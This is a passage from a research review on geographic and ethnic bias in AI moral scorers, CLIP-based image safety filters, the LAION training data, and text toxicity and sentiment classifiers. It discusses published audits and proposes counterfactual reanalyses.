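The journal version appeared in the April 2026 issue of *Topics in Cognitive Science*. Yang Xu's publication list at the University of Toronto describes the conference paper as a shorter version. Zhu and colleagues kept the abstract almost identical, including its reference to "implicit biases in news categories and geopolitical discussions", so they still interpret the regional differences as bias.

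### How much war pictures could explain

Zhu and colleagues use "bias" to mean that the newspaper chose an unrepresentative set of pictures, not that the scorer marks some places down. They treat the scorer as a measuring instrument and attribute the differences it finds to the news. Their explanation, war, is plausible, and a rough calculation suggests that it could account for the differences on its own.

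Differences in subject matter could produce a gap between regions' average scores even if place had no effect on the score. If photographs of conflict averaged 2.0 and all others 3.1, wherever they came from, each extra ten percentage points of conflict photographs would lower a region's average by 0.11. In the World Press Photo yearbooks, conflict was the subject of 27.8% of photographs from Africa and 9.0% of those from North America. If the New York Times had the same proportions, Africa's average would be about 0.21 lower than North America's, slightly more than the gap between health and technology. Both scores are assumptions, and a newspaper's proportions will differ from a contest's.

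Zhu and colleagues need more support for their claim that *most* of the Times's pictures from Africa and the Middle East show warfare. They illustrate it with captions but don't count the pictures by subject. World Press Photo juries favour dramatic pictures, yet little more than a quarter of the African photographs they chose showed conflict. The Times's Middle East section may have had a higher share during the wars in Syria, Iraq and Yemen, but foreign pages also carry pictures of elections, funerals, refugee camps and meetings of ministers. Some of these would score low even though they don't show war.

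Europe scored lower than the United States, which suggests that the scorer wasn't simply marking down signs of poverty. In those years the foreign desk was covering Europe's debt crisis, the war in eastern Ukraine, the arrival of refugees and several terrorist attacks. In the World Press Photo archive the order is reversed, with 27% of European photographs counted as negative and 40% of North American ones. Most of that contest's jurors were European, while the Times is an American newspaper. In both cases the home region looks better, as one would expect if distant places need bad news to get attention and nearby places don't.

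The comparison covers only two archives, and they measure different things. Another possible explanation is that the scorer favours scenes that look American over European ones, since CLIP learned from captions found largely through English search terms and most of SMID's raters were American. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that prejudice against poor countries accounts for the whole ordering.

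### The caption problem

Zhu and colleagues used Azure's captions for the SMID images but journalists' captions for the newspaper photographs. Programs like Azure's mostly describe what is visible. Biten and colleagues note that news captions "offer a contextualized interpretation" instead of describing the objects in a scene. By their count, 95% of caption sentences in GoodNews contain a named entity, such as a person, organisation, place or date. The figure is zero in a standard set of descriptive captions, which leaves out names by design.

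In a separate count, Tran and colleagues found a named entity in 97% of GoodNews captions and a person's name in 68%. In their larger set of New York Times photographs, the names of countries, cities and states are among the four most common types of named entity. Not every caption gives the location. For example, the caption of one picture from an article about day care in Japan describes only a nursery school teacher showing a bug to his class. But the name of a person or organisation can also indicate a country.

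Another result from Tran and colleagues shows how much of a news caption comes from outside the picture. They trained a program to write captions for GoodNews from the article alone, and scored its captions by their similarity to the journalists' own, with more weight on uncommon words. The program scored 40.9, about three quarters of the 53.8 scored by their full system, which also used the image.

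All this matters because of how the scorer combines its inputs. Apart from a rescaling of the embeddings to a standard length, the morality score of a photograph and its caption is

score = w·e(image) + w·e(caption) + b

where e gives the CLIP embedding, w holds the fitted weights and b is a constant. The same weights apply to both parts, so the regression has no separate setting for how far to trust the caption. If an editor changes the place name in a caption from A to B and leaves the photograph alone, the score changes by

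w·[e(caption with B) − e(caption with A)]

Any such change is an association effect.

It might seem that a scorer can't have learned anything about Mosul if none of its training captions mentioned Mosul. But ridge regression builds its weights out of the training examples. Once the average has been subtracted from every embedding, the weights have the form

w = Σ cᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the combined embedding of the i-th rated photograph and its caption, and cᵢ is a number that the regression assigns to it. The effect of adding a place name therefore depends on whether the name moves the caption's embedding towards scenes that people rated low or towards scenes they rated high. CLIP learned where to put "Mosul" from captions on the web. If those captions mostly accompanied pictures of ruins and soldiers, adding the name to a caption could lower the score in much the same way as adding the word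 "ruins". This is a route by which source media could affect a moral scorer even if nobody who rated its training pictures had a particular place in mind.

Nobody has published a measurement of this effect's size in Zhu and colleagues' scorer. It could be tiny, because captions average 18 words and a place name is only one or two of them, and the name may move the embedding in a direction that has little to do with morality. Words for events probably matter more. "Rebels with the body of the commander" doesn't name a place, but its words alone could lower the score of a picture in which the body is hard to make out.

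Such a caption may accurately describe the picture, and a person who read it might also judge the scene more harshly. SMID can't show whether this happens, because its raters judged photographs without news captions. As Condez and colleagues point out, datasets of this kind can't be used to study how text and images jointly affect moral interpretation. When a caption changes the score of a newspaper photograph, there are therefore no human ratings to check whether the change is right.

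### A reanalysis that would separate the effects

The materials for a better test already exist. Zhu and colleagues have released their code, and Tran and colleagues downloaded 99.2% of the GoodNews images. The test would score the same photographs in several ways and measure how the gap between two regions changes. The figures in the table are invented to show how to read the results.

| Version of the score | Invented gap | What the change from the row above estimates |
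|---|---|---|
| Image and full caption | 0.20 | – |
| Image and caption with place cues masked | 0.17 | Effect of names in captions: 0.03 |
| Image only | 0.12 | Effect of the rest of the caption: 0.05 |
| Image only, within matched subjects | 0.03 | Effect of different subjects: 0.09 |

Masking the captions could largely reuse the method of Biten and colleagues, who trained their caption writer on captions in which software had replaced names with labels such as PERSON, ORGANIZATION and DATE. Removing only countries and cities would not be enough, because "Syrian", "Boko Haram" and "Mr. Netanyahu" also indicate a place. CLIP rarely saw labels like PERSON in its training, so ordinary phrases like "a city" or "an official" would be safer substitutes. It would also be useful to run a counterfactual test that swaps names, for instance replacing Nairobi with Cleveland in a caption about people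 waiting for a bus. The change in score, averaged over many captions and many pairs of names, would directly measure the association effect of the names.

Analysts could leave the captions out and use the image-only regression, which is almost as accurate on SMID. That regression has different weights, though, so part of any change in scores could come from the new fit rather than from removing the captions. To check, analysts could keep the original scorer and give every photograph the same neutral caption. They could also have Azure caption the newspaper photographs, to match how Zhu and colleagues trained the scorer, although Azure's descriptions might have geographic biases of their own.

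An image-only score can still respond to place, since CLIP recognises many places from the picture alone. If the regional gap stayed at 0.20 without the captions, that would rule out the captions as the cause but would not show whether the cause was war or the look of the place.

Matching the photographs by subject would resolve most of the remaining ambiguity. Human coders would sort a sample from each region by subject, and analysts would then split the gap into its composition and association parts. Routine subjects, such as press conferences, portraits, classrooms and football matches, would be the most useful because they look much the same in Nairobi as in Albany. The coders would need narrow categories, since "hospital" could cover both a vaccination and the aftermath of a bombing. Having CLIP do the sorting would be less work but partly circular. If CLIP tended to label a crowd in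 Cairo as a protest and a similar crowd in Chicago as a festival, the analysis would count CLIP's association with the place as a difference in subject.

The distribution of scores could offer an earlier hint. A gap of 0.2 could arise because every photograph from a region scores 0.2 lower, or because a fifth of them score a full point lower and the rest score the same. The first pattern would suggest something that affects all the pictures, such as a place name or a style of photography, while the second would suggest a group of war or disaster pictures. Regional averages can't distinguish the two patterns, but comparing the highest-scoring half of each region's photographs would help.

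Part of the archive also needs human moral ratings. Zhu and colleagues tested the scorer on photographs from Flickr and Wikimedia Commons, but the newspaper photographs had no such ratings, and the scorer's errors might differ between regions. If its typical error on a single photograph were half a point, ratings of 1,250 photographs from each of two regions would measure the difference in average error with a standard error of about 0.02 points. The raters should include people who live in those regions. An all-American panel might mark down the same unfamiliar streets as the scorer does, which would hide the scorer's errors.

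## The LAION image dataset and the safety filters used on such data

Whether CLIP links a name like Mosul with war depends on the captions it learned from, which OpenAI has never released. The closest public substitute comes from LAION, a non-profit that collects links to web images along with their alt-text, the short description a web page stores for each picture. LAION-400M, released in 2021, has about 400 million such pairs, and LAION-5B, released a year later, has about five billion. Researchers have trained open versions of CLIP on both, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was also trained on LAION data. CLIP's own data may differ, but LAION shows the kind of data such a model learns from.

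### Which places the captions name

*Where Do Images Come From?* sampled up to a million captions for each of 20 everyday terms, such as "house", "road", "beach" or "wedding dress". The captions came from the English part of Re-LAION, a cleaned edition of LAION-5B, and from two other collections. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out any place name in a caption. A search of GeoNames, a database of places, then returned the ten closest matches, and Gemini used these to choose a country. The extra step helps with names like Cambridge, which could be in England or Massachusetts. A separate classifier removed pictures that did not show what the term describes.

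The researchers had labelled 5,000 web captions by hand. On these, 91% of the countries the method assigned were correct, and it found 93% of the countries it should have. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Yemen and Botswana, so a failure to recognise their towns probably doesn't explain the results.

The table shows how the captions that name a place divide among continents, averaged over the everyday terms. The captions in the other four languages come from a multilingual part of the same collection.

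| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 40.9% | 47.4% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| South America | 1.6% | 26.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

A country's share of English captions correlates much more strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) than with its population (0.26). South America's share rises from 1.6% in English captions to 26.4% in Spanish ones, while Africa's stays below 4% in all five languages tested. The researchers did not test French, Arabic, Portuguese or Swahili, in which African places would presumably appear more often.

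In the English Re-LAION data, 55.1% of captions name no place. The proportion is 83% for kitchens and 17% for hotels. People seldom mention where a kitchen is except in property listings, so a model trains on many ordinary interiors without learning which country they are in. It learns what "Lagos" looks like from captions whose writers had some reason to mention Lagos. The researchers' examples include a "house" caption advertising a four-bedroom home in Rochester and a "road" caption that is a headline about five accidents in a week on a road in Nigeria.

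Two examples are too few to characterize either country, and a list of words like "beach" and "kitchen" can't measure how much war the dataset contains. The researchers do make one comparison relevant to what appears alongside places. They measured the variety of each country's pictures with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a collection holds. Norway appears more often than Mexico but with less variety. When they read the captions to find out why, Norway's were mostly about mountains, views and bridges, while Mexico's covered many themes, including the police and migrants. A model could learn a pleasant association with Norway and a mixed one with Mexico from such captions. But this was an informal reading of two countries' captions, and nobody scored how positive or negative they were.

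### What people appear beside

In a much larger study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined the people in the pictures. They used the 376 million pairs they had managed to download in 2022. An object detector drew a box around each person it found. After they dropped boxes too small to judge, just under 200 million people remained, in about 108 million images.

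They could not ask humans to label that many people, so they trained a classifier to do it. They chose seven categories of perceived race or ethnicity (Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White) and matched each with a set of countries and other terms. They drew a million images per category from those whose captions contained these terms, and had three AI models label the person in each. They kept only the images on which all three models agreed with the caption. Their final set had 25,000 images for each category and another 25,000 in which no category was apparent.

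The classifier gave the agreed label to 87.4% of the images held back for testing. Two people also labelled 648 images independently. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the people, and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people disagree a good deal about who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The classifier gave no category for more than half of the boxes.

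Girrbach and colleagues then searched the web captions for 63 words related to crime, including "terrorist", "looting", "corruption", "suspect" and "arrest". The table compares each group's share of the images whose captions contain these words with its share of all images.

| Perceived group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
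| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

A 206% increase means that people who look Middle Eastern make up about three times their usual share. Some of this increase could come from gender, since men's share also rises, by 57%. But if crime words depended on gender alone, even an all-male group would rise by only about 57%, so gender can't explain most of the Middle Eastern figure. It could explain the whole figure for Black people only if nearly all of those pictured were men.

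The captions also differ in tone across groups. Girrbach and colleagues scored them with VADER, a program that rates text by fixed rules, and set neutral captions aside. Of the remaining captions for people who looked Middle Eastern, 40% were negative, the highest share of any group. These captions also had the lowest average score, 0.03, compared with about 0.11 for White and Southeast Asian people. VADER was not trained on LAION, so the dataset's associations can't have shaped its scoring rules.

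A picture with a crime word in its caption might show a suspect, a judge, a grieving relative or a minister condemning an attack. CLIP's training moves the picture's embedding towards the caption's in every case, so thousands of accurate reports about the victims of terrorism could teach a model to associate people who look like the victims with the word "terrorist".

The themes of the pictures support the same conclusion. Girrbach and colleagues had an AI model describe each detected person, then looked for topics that appeared with one group more often than expected by chance. For Middle Eastern men, these included weapons, the military and drought. For Black women, they included poverty, hunger, sport and beauty, and for White women, pregnancy, flowers and surfing. Because the descriptions come from the pictures rather than the web captions, they suggest that the groups appear in different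 kinds of scene, which is a composition effect in the terms used for the newspaper photographs. The describing model may add its own stereotypes, although its descriptions rarely used crime words and were generally positive in tone.

### How far this is evidence about places

Perceived ethnicity doesn't reliably show where a person lives. A man in Detroit and a man in Dakar may both be labeled Black, and a politician in Beirut may be labeled White. But the labels are more closely tied to geography than they look, because Girrbach and colleagues found their training images partly by searching for country names, and each box includes the person's clothes and some background. One of their examples shows a speaker in a white robe and headscarf at an event in Dubai.

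This also creates a risk of circularity. If many pictures captioned with the names of Middle Eastern countries show soldiers, the classifier may have learned to treat a uniform or a rifle as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern. It would then label too many armed men as Middle Eastern, and the figure of 206% would be too high. The two human labellers might make the same assumption, so their agreement with the classifier doesn't rule out this error.

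The figures also don't separate news images from the rest of the dataset, which includes film stills, stock images, book covers and product pages. A still of an actor playing a terrorist adds to the count just as a news photograph does. The crime results are consistent with the view that models learn from media to link some people with violence, but "media" would have to include fictional films as well as news.

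Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for country names, but only to count them. China came first with 1.78 million images, followed by France, the United States and India. This ranking is very different from the American dominance in *Where Do Images Come From?*, probably mainly because of the method. An American captioning a picture of a house in Rochester doesn't need to add "United States", so a search for country names misses it. A search for "China" also finds pictures of crockery, which may be one reason under a quarter of those images show a person, compared with 36% for the United States.

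Testing directly for differences between places would require little new data. Researchers could take pictures that show people and compare how often crime words occur in captions that name Iraq, Nigeria or Norway. They could also include captions that name only a city, such as Mosul, Lagos or Bergen, by using the kind of place recognition used on Re-LAION. Sorting the results by website would then separate news captions from the rest.

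### From the captions to the model

A pattern in the training data matters to a scorer only if the model learns it. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender. They took words for social roles and groups, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word c, they calculated what share of the matching LAION images showed women, counting only images that showed women alone or men alone. Then they measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associate the word with each gender:

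d(c) = [average cos(x, c) over images x of women − average cos(y, c) over images y of men] / s

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction, and s is the standard deviation of the similarities. A linear fit explained 57–71% of the variance in the model's bias, depending on the photographs used. For Stable Diffusion, it explained about 64%. The paper summarises this as 60–70%.

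The 60–70% figure for gender should not be applied to countries. Girrbach and colleagues' same analysis for race and ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White, and many countries are rarer still in the captions. Even for gender, the relationship was weak among crime words and personality traits, which are closest to what a moral scorer measures. Nearly all of the crime words were associated more with men in both the data and the model, but a stronger association in the data did not reliably predict a stronger one in the model. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. The 60–70% also comes from a correlation across words, so it does not mean that removing those captions would remove that much of the bias.

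An example in *Where Do Images Come From?* suggests that a model can depart from its training data. When prompted for photographs of cars in India, an early version of Stable Diffusion, trained on LAION, produced old and dilapidated ones, although LAION's pictures of Indian cars vary widely. This happened much less for American cars. Across all the countries and subjects, real pictures were 2.7 times as diverse as generated ones. A generator that reduces a varied collection to a few typical images can make a country look poorer than it does in the training data. CLIP isn't a generator, so its embeddings don't necessarily simplify the data in this way.

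### Valence in embeddings and the words that follow

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, examined two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2, a similar model from Salesforce. They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. For each portrait, they measured whether its embedding was closer to 25 very positive words or to 25 very negative ones:

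lean(x) = [average cos(x, positive words) − average cos(x, negative words)] / s

If the embeddings all have the same length, the numerator of this fraction equals w·e(x), where w is the average embedding of the positive words minus that of the negative words. This is a linear scorer like the one Zhu and colleagues fitted, except that its weights come from words rather than human ratings.

In tests that combined portraits with written group names, the results for Black women leaned furthest towards the negative words, followed by those for Black men. The results for Asian women leaned furthest towards the positive words, and those for White men and women fell in between. The portraits show faces without scenes of war or poverty, so the mix of subjects can't explain the gaps between groups, which are evidence of an association effect.

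They then had the models retrieve the 500 closest matches to each portrait from sentences built around roughly 20,000 words. A portrait that leaned negative usually retrieved more negative words, with an average correlation of 0.81. The average was 0.83 over all 114 analyses, which also covered retrieval in the other direction. Some correlation is expected because both measurements use the same embeddings, but it is not automatic, since it varied between groups and was often higher in the larger CLIP model. Valence in an embedding can affect any later calculation that uses it, including a moral score.

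The database comes from the United States, and the study does not compare countries. A penalty for Black Americans could be similar, weaker or stronger in photographs from Lagos, where clothes, buildings and captions provide different cues.

*Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) did include country names in its test. It gave four models a face and a set of phrases that differed only in the country, such as "a criminal person from Kenya", and recorded which phrase matched best. The paper states that BLIP-2 linked all negative traits in Black people to the Democratic Republic of Congo, but its tables don't support this.

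| Trait in the phrase | Country BLIP-2 chose most often for Black faces | Share of faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | DR Congo | 80% |
| Criminal | DR Congo | 86% |
| Poor | DR Congo | 88% |
| Hardworking | DR Congo | 91% |
| Honest | Ethiopia | 71% |
| Lazy | Ethiopia | 72% |

Congo was the most frequent choice for four of the six negative traits and two of the six positive ones, so there may be a slight negative lean. But "hardworking" produced it more often than "criminal", and BLIP-2 strongly favoured it even when the phrase mentioned no trait. For Middle Eastern faces, BLIP-2 chose Jordan about 98% of the time for both "honest" and "dangerous". Its choice of country depends mostly on the kind of face rather than the trait. A test of valence would keep the country the same and compare how well "honest" and "criminal" fit the same picture.

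With real scenes, a model may also guess where a picture comes from by how rich the place looks. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a retitled and more detailed version of the study that found Gemini answering "São Paulo" for much of Brazil, argues that models often assign modern streets to rich countries and rural or run-down ones to poorer countries. GPT-4o placed city scenes from Cape Town in San Diego and Nice, and a Llama model placed a tidy street in Brasília in Sydney. These are single examples, and Huang and colleagues give no rate. One of their rural examples is a Madrid scene placed in Seville, which is also in Spain, so it does not show a shift to a poorer country.

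If the tendency is real, it would change which pictures a place penalty affects. A modern street in Cape Town that a model mistakes for California would avoid any penalty for being African, while a poor street nearby would get the full penalty. The scorer would then exaggerate differences within South Africa as well as between South Africa and the United States. A scorer also does not need to recognise the exact place for a penalty to apply. GPT-4o named the right city for only 22% of Huang and colleagues' Nigerian street views but the right continent for 95%, so an association with "Africa" could affect nearly all of them.

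### How filters choose the pictures

Raw web data contains many useless image-caption pairs and some harmful ones, so developers filter it. A common quality filter uses an existing CLIP model to compute the similarity between each image and its caption, and discards pairs that score below a threshold. This removes images with captions like "IMG_0042", but it also means that CLIP's scores determine which descriptions count as good.

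*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong et al., 2024) audits this filter on CommonPool, the unfiltered web collection behind DataComp. Hong and colleagues found that the filter was more likely to exclude data about non-Western regions or LGBTQ+ identity. They also object that developers justify the filter by the resulting models' accuracy on standard tests, which don't measure the filter's effects on society. In DataComp1B, the collection profiled in *Where Do Images Come From?*, 3.7% of the captions that name a place are from Africa, but that figure covers only what remained after filtering, so it doesn't show how much the filter removed.

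Filtering out pictures of a place could make it look bad if the filter favours stereotypes, although losing pictures wouldn't do so by itself. Suppose CLIP learned the name "Mosul" from war reports, and so scores it as a better match for a picture of a ruined street than for one of a wedding. A strict threshold would then keep the street picture and discard the wedding picture, and a model trained on the filtered data would learn an even narrower view of the city. The finding on exclusion makes this worth checking but doesn't show that it happens. Filters do seem to matter for bias in general. Ghate and colleagues mention their own comparison of 131 CLIP models, in which the choice of training data and filter predicted bias better than a model's size or design.

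Safety filters look for harmful content instead. Q16, the detector that Schramowski and colleagues built from CLIP and SMID, compares each image with two reference embeddings. These start out as CLIP's embeddings of the sentence "This image is about something positive" and the same with "negative", and training on SMID then adjusts them without changing CLIP itself. The probability that an image x is inappropriate is

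p(x) = exp(cos(x, n)) / [exp(cos(x, n)) + exp(cos(x, g))]

where n and g are the adjusted negative and positive embeddings.

Schramowski and colleagues ran a stricter version of Q16, with only the very lowest-rated photographs as negative examples, on 1.33 million images from ImageNet. It flagged 40,501 of them, about 3%. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but it also flagged burning buildings, accidents and injured people. It correctly flagged a picture of a harmed woman in an abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Middle East, which an earlier search by hand had missed. They did not test whether Q16 would also flag an unharmed woman in an abaya.

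Images of poverty might also trigger Q16. SMID's negative concepts include inequality and exploitation, and a worker told to find a photograph of inequality may well have chosen one of a slum. If raters gave such pictures low scores, Q16 could treat poor housing as inappropriate. Schramowski and colleagues present Q16 mainly as a tool for documenting datasets, though they note that it could also help curate them.

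Even a filter that worked perfectly would remove more pictures from some places than from others. Suppose a filter discards 80% of conflict photographs and 2% of everything else, wherever they were taken. Conflict made up 27.8% of World Press Photo's pictures from Africa and 9.0% of those from North America, so the filter would delete 24% of the African photographs and 9% of the North American ones. Africa would have fewer pictures in the training data, but only about 7% of them would show conflict. A higher deletion rate is therefore weak evidence of bias against a place, and the remaining pictures can even make that place look less violent. The fairer comparison is the false positive rate, the share of harmless pictures that a filter wrongly flags.

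### What audits of safety filters have measured

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured exactly that rate, but by gender, skin tone and age. NSFW stands for "not safe for work", which in practice mostly means sexual content. They tested three classifiers:

- A conventional image network, which the makers of another web dataset used to filter it.
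- A small classifier on top of CLIP embeddings, which LAION supplied with LAION-5B so that users could filter the data themselves.
- The safety checker in Stable Diffusion, which flags an image if its CLIP embedding is close enough to any of 17 undisclosed concepts. LAION-400M's makers filtered it in a similar way.

Leu and colleagues ran the safety filters on photographs from two standard collections that they treated as safe, so every flag counted as an error. The largest differences came from LAION's classifier on a set of web images. It flagged 18.5% of pictures of women, compared with 0.7% of pictures of men; it flagged 8.4% of pictures of people with lighter skin, compared with 1.9% for people with darker skin. It flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people.

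The result for skin tone is contrary to what the crime words in LAION's captions might suggest. But these filters look for sexual content, not violence, so a different part of the web probably shaped them. Leu and colleagues also urge caution because their data had about eight times as many light-skinned people as dark-skinned ones, and the two groups may differ in how many young women or posed portraits they include. For geography, it matters more that such a filter could affect countries unequally without responding to place, since a country whose pictures show more women would lose more of its pictures.

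A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares the false positive rates of image safety filters by the country a photograph shows. This is true for both older filters and newer guard models, which are vision-language models that check images against a written policy. In related work, *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tests vision-language models on hateful memes from several cultures and finds a persistent Western bias, even in large models. According to the paper, this bias could leave harmful memes from elsewhere undetected while harmless ones get flagged. Translating a meme into English before checking it consistently failed to help, because the translation lost the cultural context. These results may not apply to a photograph of a street, since a meme depends on its words and on shared references.

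*CuRSE-Bench* (November 2026) concerns the safety of image generators. AI judges rate how harmful written requests for images are, but they do not rate photographs. One judge is told to use no specialist cultural knowledge, while others play experts on a region. The Middle East expert is told to look out for things such as coded insults against religious minorities, jihadist imagery and references to the morality police. Such knowledge should help a judge catch threats that outsiders miss. It might also make the judge suspicious of an ordinary request for a picture of a mosque, so the test should also include harmless requests from each region.

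The missing test, which would be fairly easy to run, is to compare how Q16, the LAION classifier and a current guard model score photographs of the same everyday objects from different countries. Dollar Street and GeoDE contain such photographs from many parts of the world, gathered by hand or from paid contributors to avoid depending on what appears on the web. Almost any flag on a stove, a toothbrush or a front door is a false positive, so crime and war could hardly explain a difference between countries. With 5,000 photographs from each of two countries, a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 2% would be about four times its standard error. The comparison would still need to allow for income, because a filter that flags a stove in Malawi may be reacting to a dirt floor, and might do the same in Kentucky.

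## Country names in toxicity, hate-speech and emotion classifiers

For text, researchers have already run counterfactual tests, on classifiers that look for toxicity, hate speech or emotion in reviews, comments and tweets.

### Swapping the place in a sentence

A researcher takes a set of sentences, makes one version of each for place A and one for place B, and runs the classifier on both. If R is the score, the average difference over N sentences is

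(1/N) Σ [R(sentence with A) − R(sentence with B)]

and an average of zero means that the classifier favours neither place overall. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, used this measure to test sentiment classifiers for racial and anti-immigrant bias. Their classifiers rate text from 1 to 5, so the average could range from −4 to 4.

The same average can come from many small changes or a few large ones, so the researchers also counted how often each rating changed to each other rating. Their simplest German classifier, trained only on Amazon reviews, switched from very positive to very negative when a sentence mentioned a member of a minority. A version built on a pretrained model tended to change from neutral to negative. Pretraining reduced the overall bias in every language they tested, so general web text doesn't always make a classifier more biased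 than its task data alone would.

The sentences can come from fixed templates, such as "The conversation with ⟨person⟩ was irritating". One English test set has 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates. Every group appears in the same sentences, so subject matter can't explain a difference between groups. But real posts are longer and messier, and rewording a template can change the result.

*BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) makes its templates from real film reviews and tweets. The software finds a person's name, infers the person's gender from the surrounding pronouns, and substitutes names from other countries. The resulting texts are closer to those a classifier processes in practice, but the rest of each text still describes the original person, and the software can only change texts in which it finds a name. The country test also uses only one male and one female name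 for each of 26 countries, so it cannot separate the effect of a country from the effect of a particular name.

A change in score is sometimes justified when the group named in a sentence changes. In *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020) point out that some rhetoric is hateful only when it refers to certain groups. "Go back to Mexico" is a familiar insult in the United States, but "Go back to Switzerland" could be a travel suggestion. Their method aims for equal scores only when the two versions have similar meanings, which they judge by the probability a language model assigns to each. This could be a problem for country names, because a model trained on a lot of news may assign a much higher probability to a sentence about a bombing when it names Iraq than when it names Iceland. The method would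 then allow unequal scores in the very cases where news coverage might have biased the classifier.

### Foreign names in tweets

In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) tested four freely available tweet classifiers, which detect sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language. The sentiment classifier had more than four million downloads a month. They took 8,891 random English tweets and used software to find people's names in them. For each tweet that contained a name, they made 50 versions per country, replacing the name with random common names from that country, matched by gender. The test changes only people's names, although the abstract refers to "country names".

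The table shows how the number of tweets with each label changed, compared with the original tweets, for eight of the 15 countries.

| Names from | Negative sentiment | Anger | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4% | +2.7% | +23.5% | +4.8% |
| United States | +5.0% | +4.0% | +22.0% | +6.1% |
| South Africa | +5.9% | +1.0% | +22.5% | +3.9% |
| Germany | +6.4% | −0.2% | +19.0% | +3.3% |
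| France | +7.7% | −2.5% | +10.5% | +0.1% |
| India | +7.9% | +8.7% | +10.0% | −1.6% |
| Turkey | +6.8% | +4.8% | +7.5% | −0.3% |
| Morocco | +4.2% | +60.3% | +2.0% | −4.9% |

The 23.5% is the increase in the number of hate labels with British names, not the share of those tweets labelled hateful, and the number was tiny to begin with. All 15 hate figures are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that the classifier had labelled only four of the original tweets as hateful. Fifty versions of each would make 200, and one version in 200 is 0.5%. The changes in the "not hateful" label then imply that a little over 500 tweets contained a name the software could replace. If so, British names raised the hate labels from 200 to 247 among roughly 26,000 altered tweets, or from about 0.8% to 1.0%. Another sample of tweets could easily put the countries in a different order.

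The rise in anger is more substantial. The classifier gives every tweet one of four emotions (joy, optimism, anger or sadness), so the gains and losses must cancel out. The published figures cancel out if about 18% of the original tweets counted as angry, which would mean that Moroccan names raised the share to about 29%. No other country's names raised it nearly as much. Morocco is the only Arab country of the 15, so the classifier may associate Arabic names in general with anger, but a few strange entries in the list of Moroccan names could have the same effect. Testing Egyptian and Jordanian names would help to distinguish these explanations.

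Barriere and Cifuentes conclude that the classifiers markedly disfavour names from less Westernised countries. The anger result for Moroccan names fits that conclusion, but much of the table doesn't. British and American names get the most hate and offensive labels, and Moroccan names increase the number of tweets labelled negative by less than British names do. Results for South Africa are close to those for Britain, although the two countries get very different news coverage. The most likely reason is that many names on the South African list are English. These classifiers seem to respond more to a name's language than to its country, so names are a weak test of whether coverage of a country has affected them.

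Negative labels also increased for every country, including the English-speaking ones. Barriere and Cifuentes think this happens because a random name can make a tweet slightly unnatural, as when a private person's name replaces a politician's. Comparing countries with each other is therefore more reliable than comparing any one country with the original tweets.

### Does an unfamiliar name lower the score?

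Barriere and Cifuentes suspected that the bias came from the pretrained models inside the classifiers. To check, they measured how familiar each altered tweet was to such a model. They hid one word at a time, asked the model how probable the hidden word was given all the others, and added up the logarithms:

familiarity(S) = Σ log P(wᵢ | the other words in S)

The study reports perplexity, which rises as familiarity falls. It compared versions of the same tweet that differed only in the name.

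Names that were less predictable to the model tended to make the predicted sentiment less positive, but the average correlation was weak, at −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was −0.18 for British names and −0.08 for Moroccan ones, so familiarity matters most among English names. For hate speech it was only 0.02. Familiarity also can't explain the hate results because the British names, which should be the most familiar to the model, produced the most hate labels.

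Still, the sentiment result suggests that source media could affect scores without portraying a place negatively. A model that has rarely seen Hungarian names may score them slightly lower just because they are rare. This differs from learning a name mainly from reports of war, and fixing it would take more text of any kind that mentions Hungarians. A correlation cannot show that rarity is the cause. Showing that would take an experiment that changes the training text.

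Unfamiliar languages had a larger effect. The researchers translated the tweets into Basque and Maori, which the models can barely process. In the Maori tweets, perplexity had a correlation of 0.22 with hate speech and 0.35 with negative sentiment, compared with 0.03 and −0.11 in English. A classifier may therefore be more likely to mark a post as hateful when it processes the language poorly.

### False alarms for six countries

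Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, looked at comments that name a country instead of changing any names. They trained an ordinary classifier, built on the language model BERT, on a collection released by Jigsaw, a Google unit, of comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. They then calculated the classifier's false positive rate for comments that mention each of six countries.

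| Country named | False positive rate in test comments | Toxic share of training comments |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 8.39% | 8.09% |
| Afghanistan | 12.90% | 6.49% |
| Iraq | 10.34% | 4.20% |
| Ireland | 2.10% | 2.75% |
| France | 2.96% | 2.09% |
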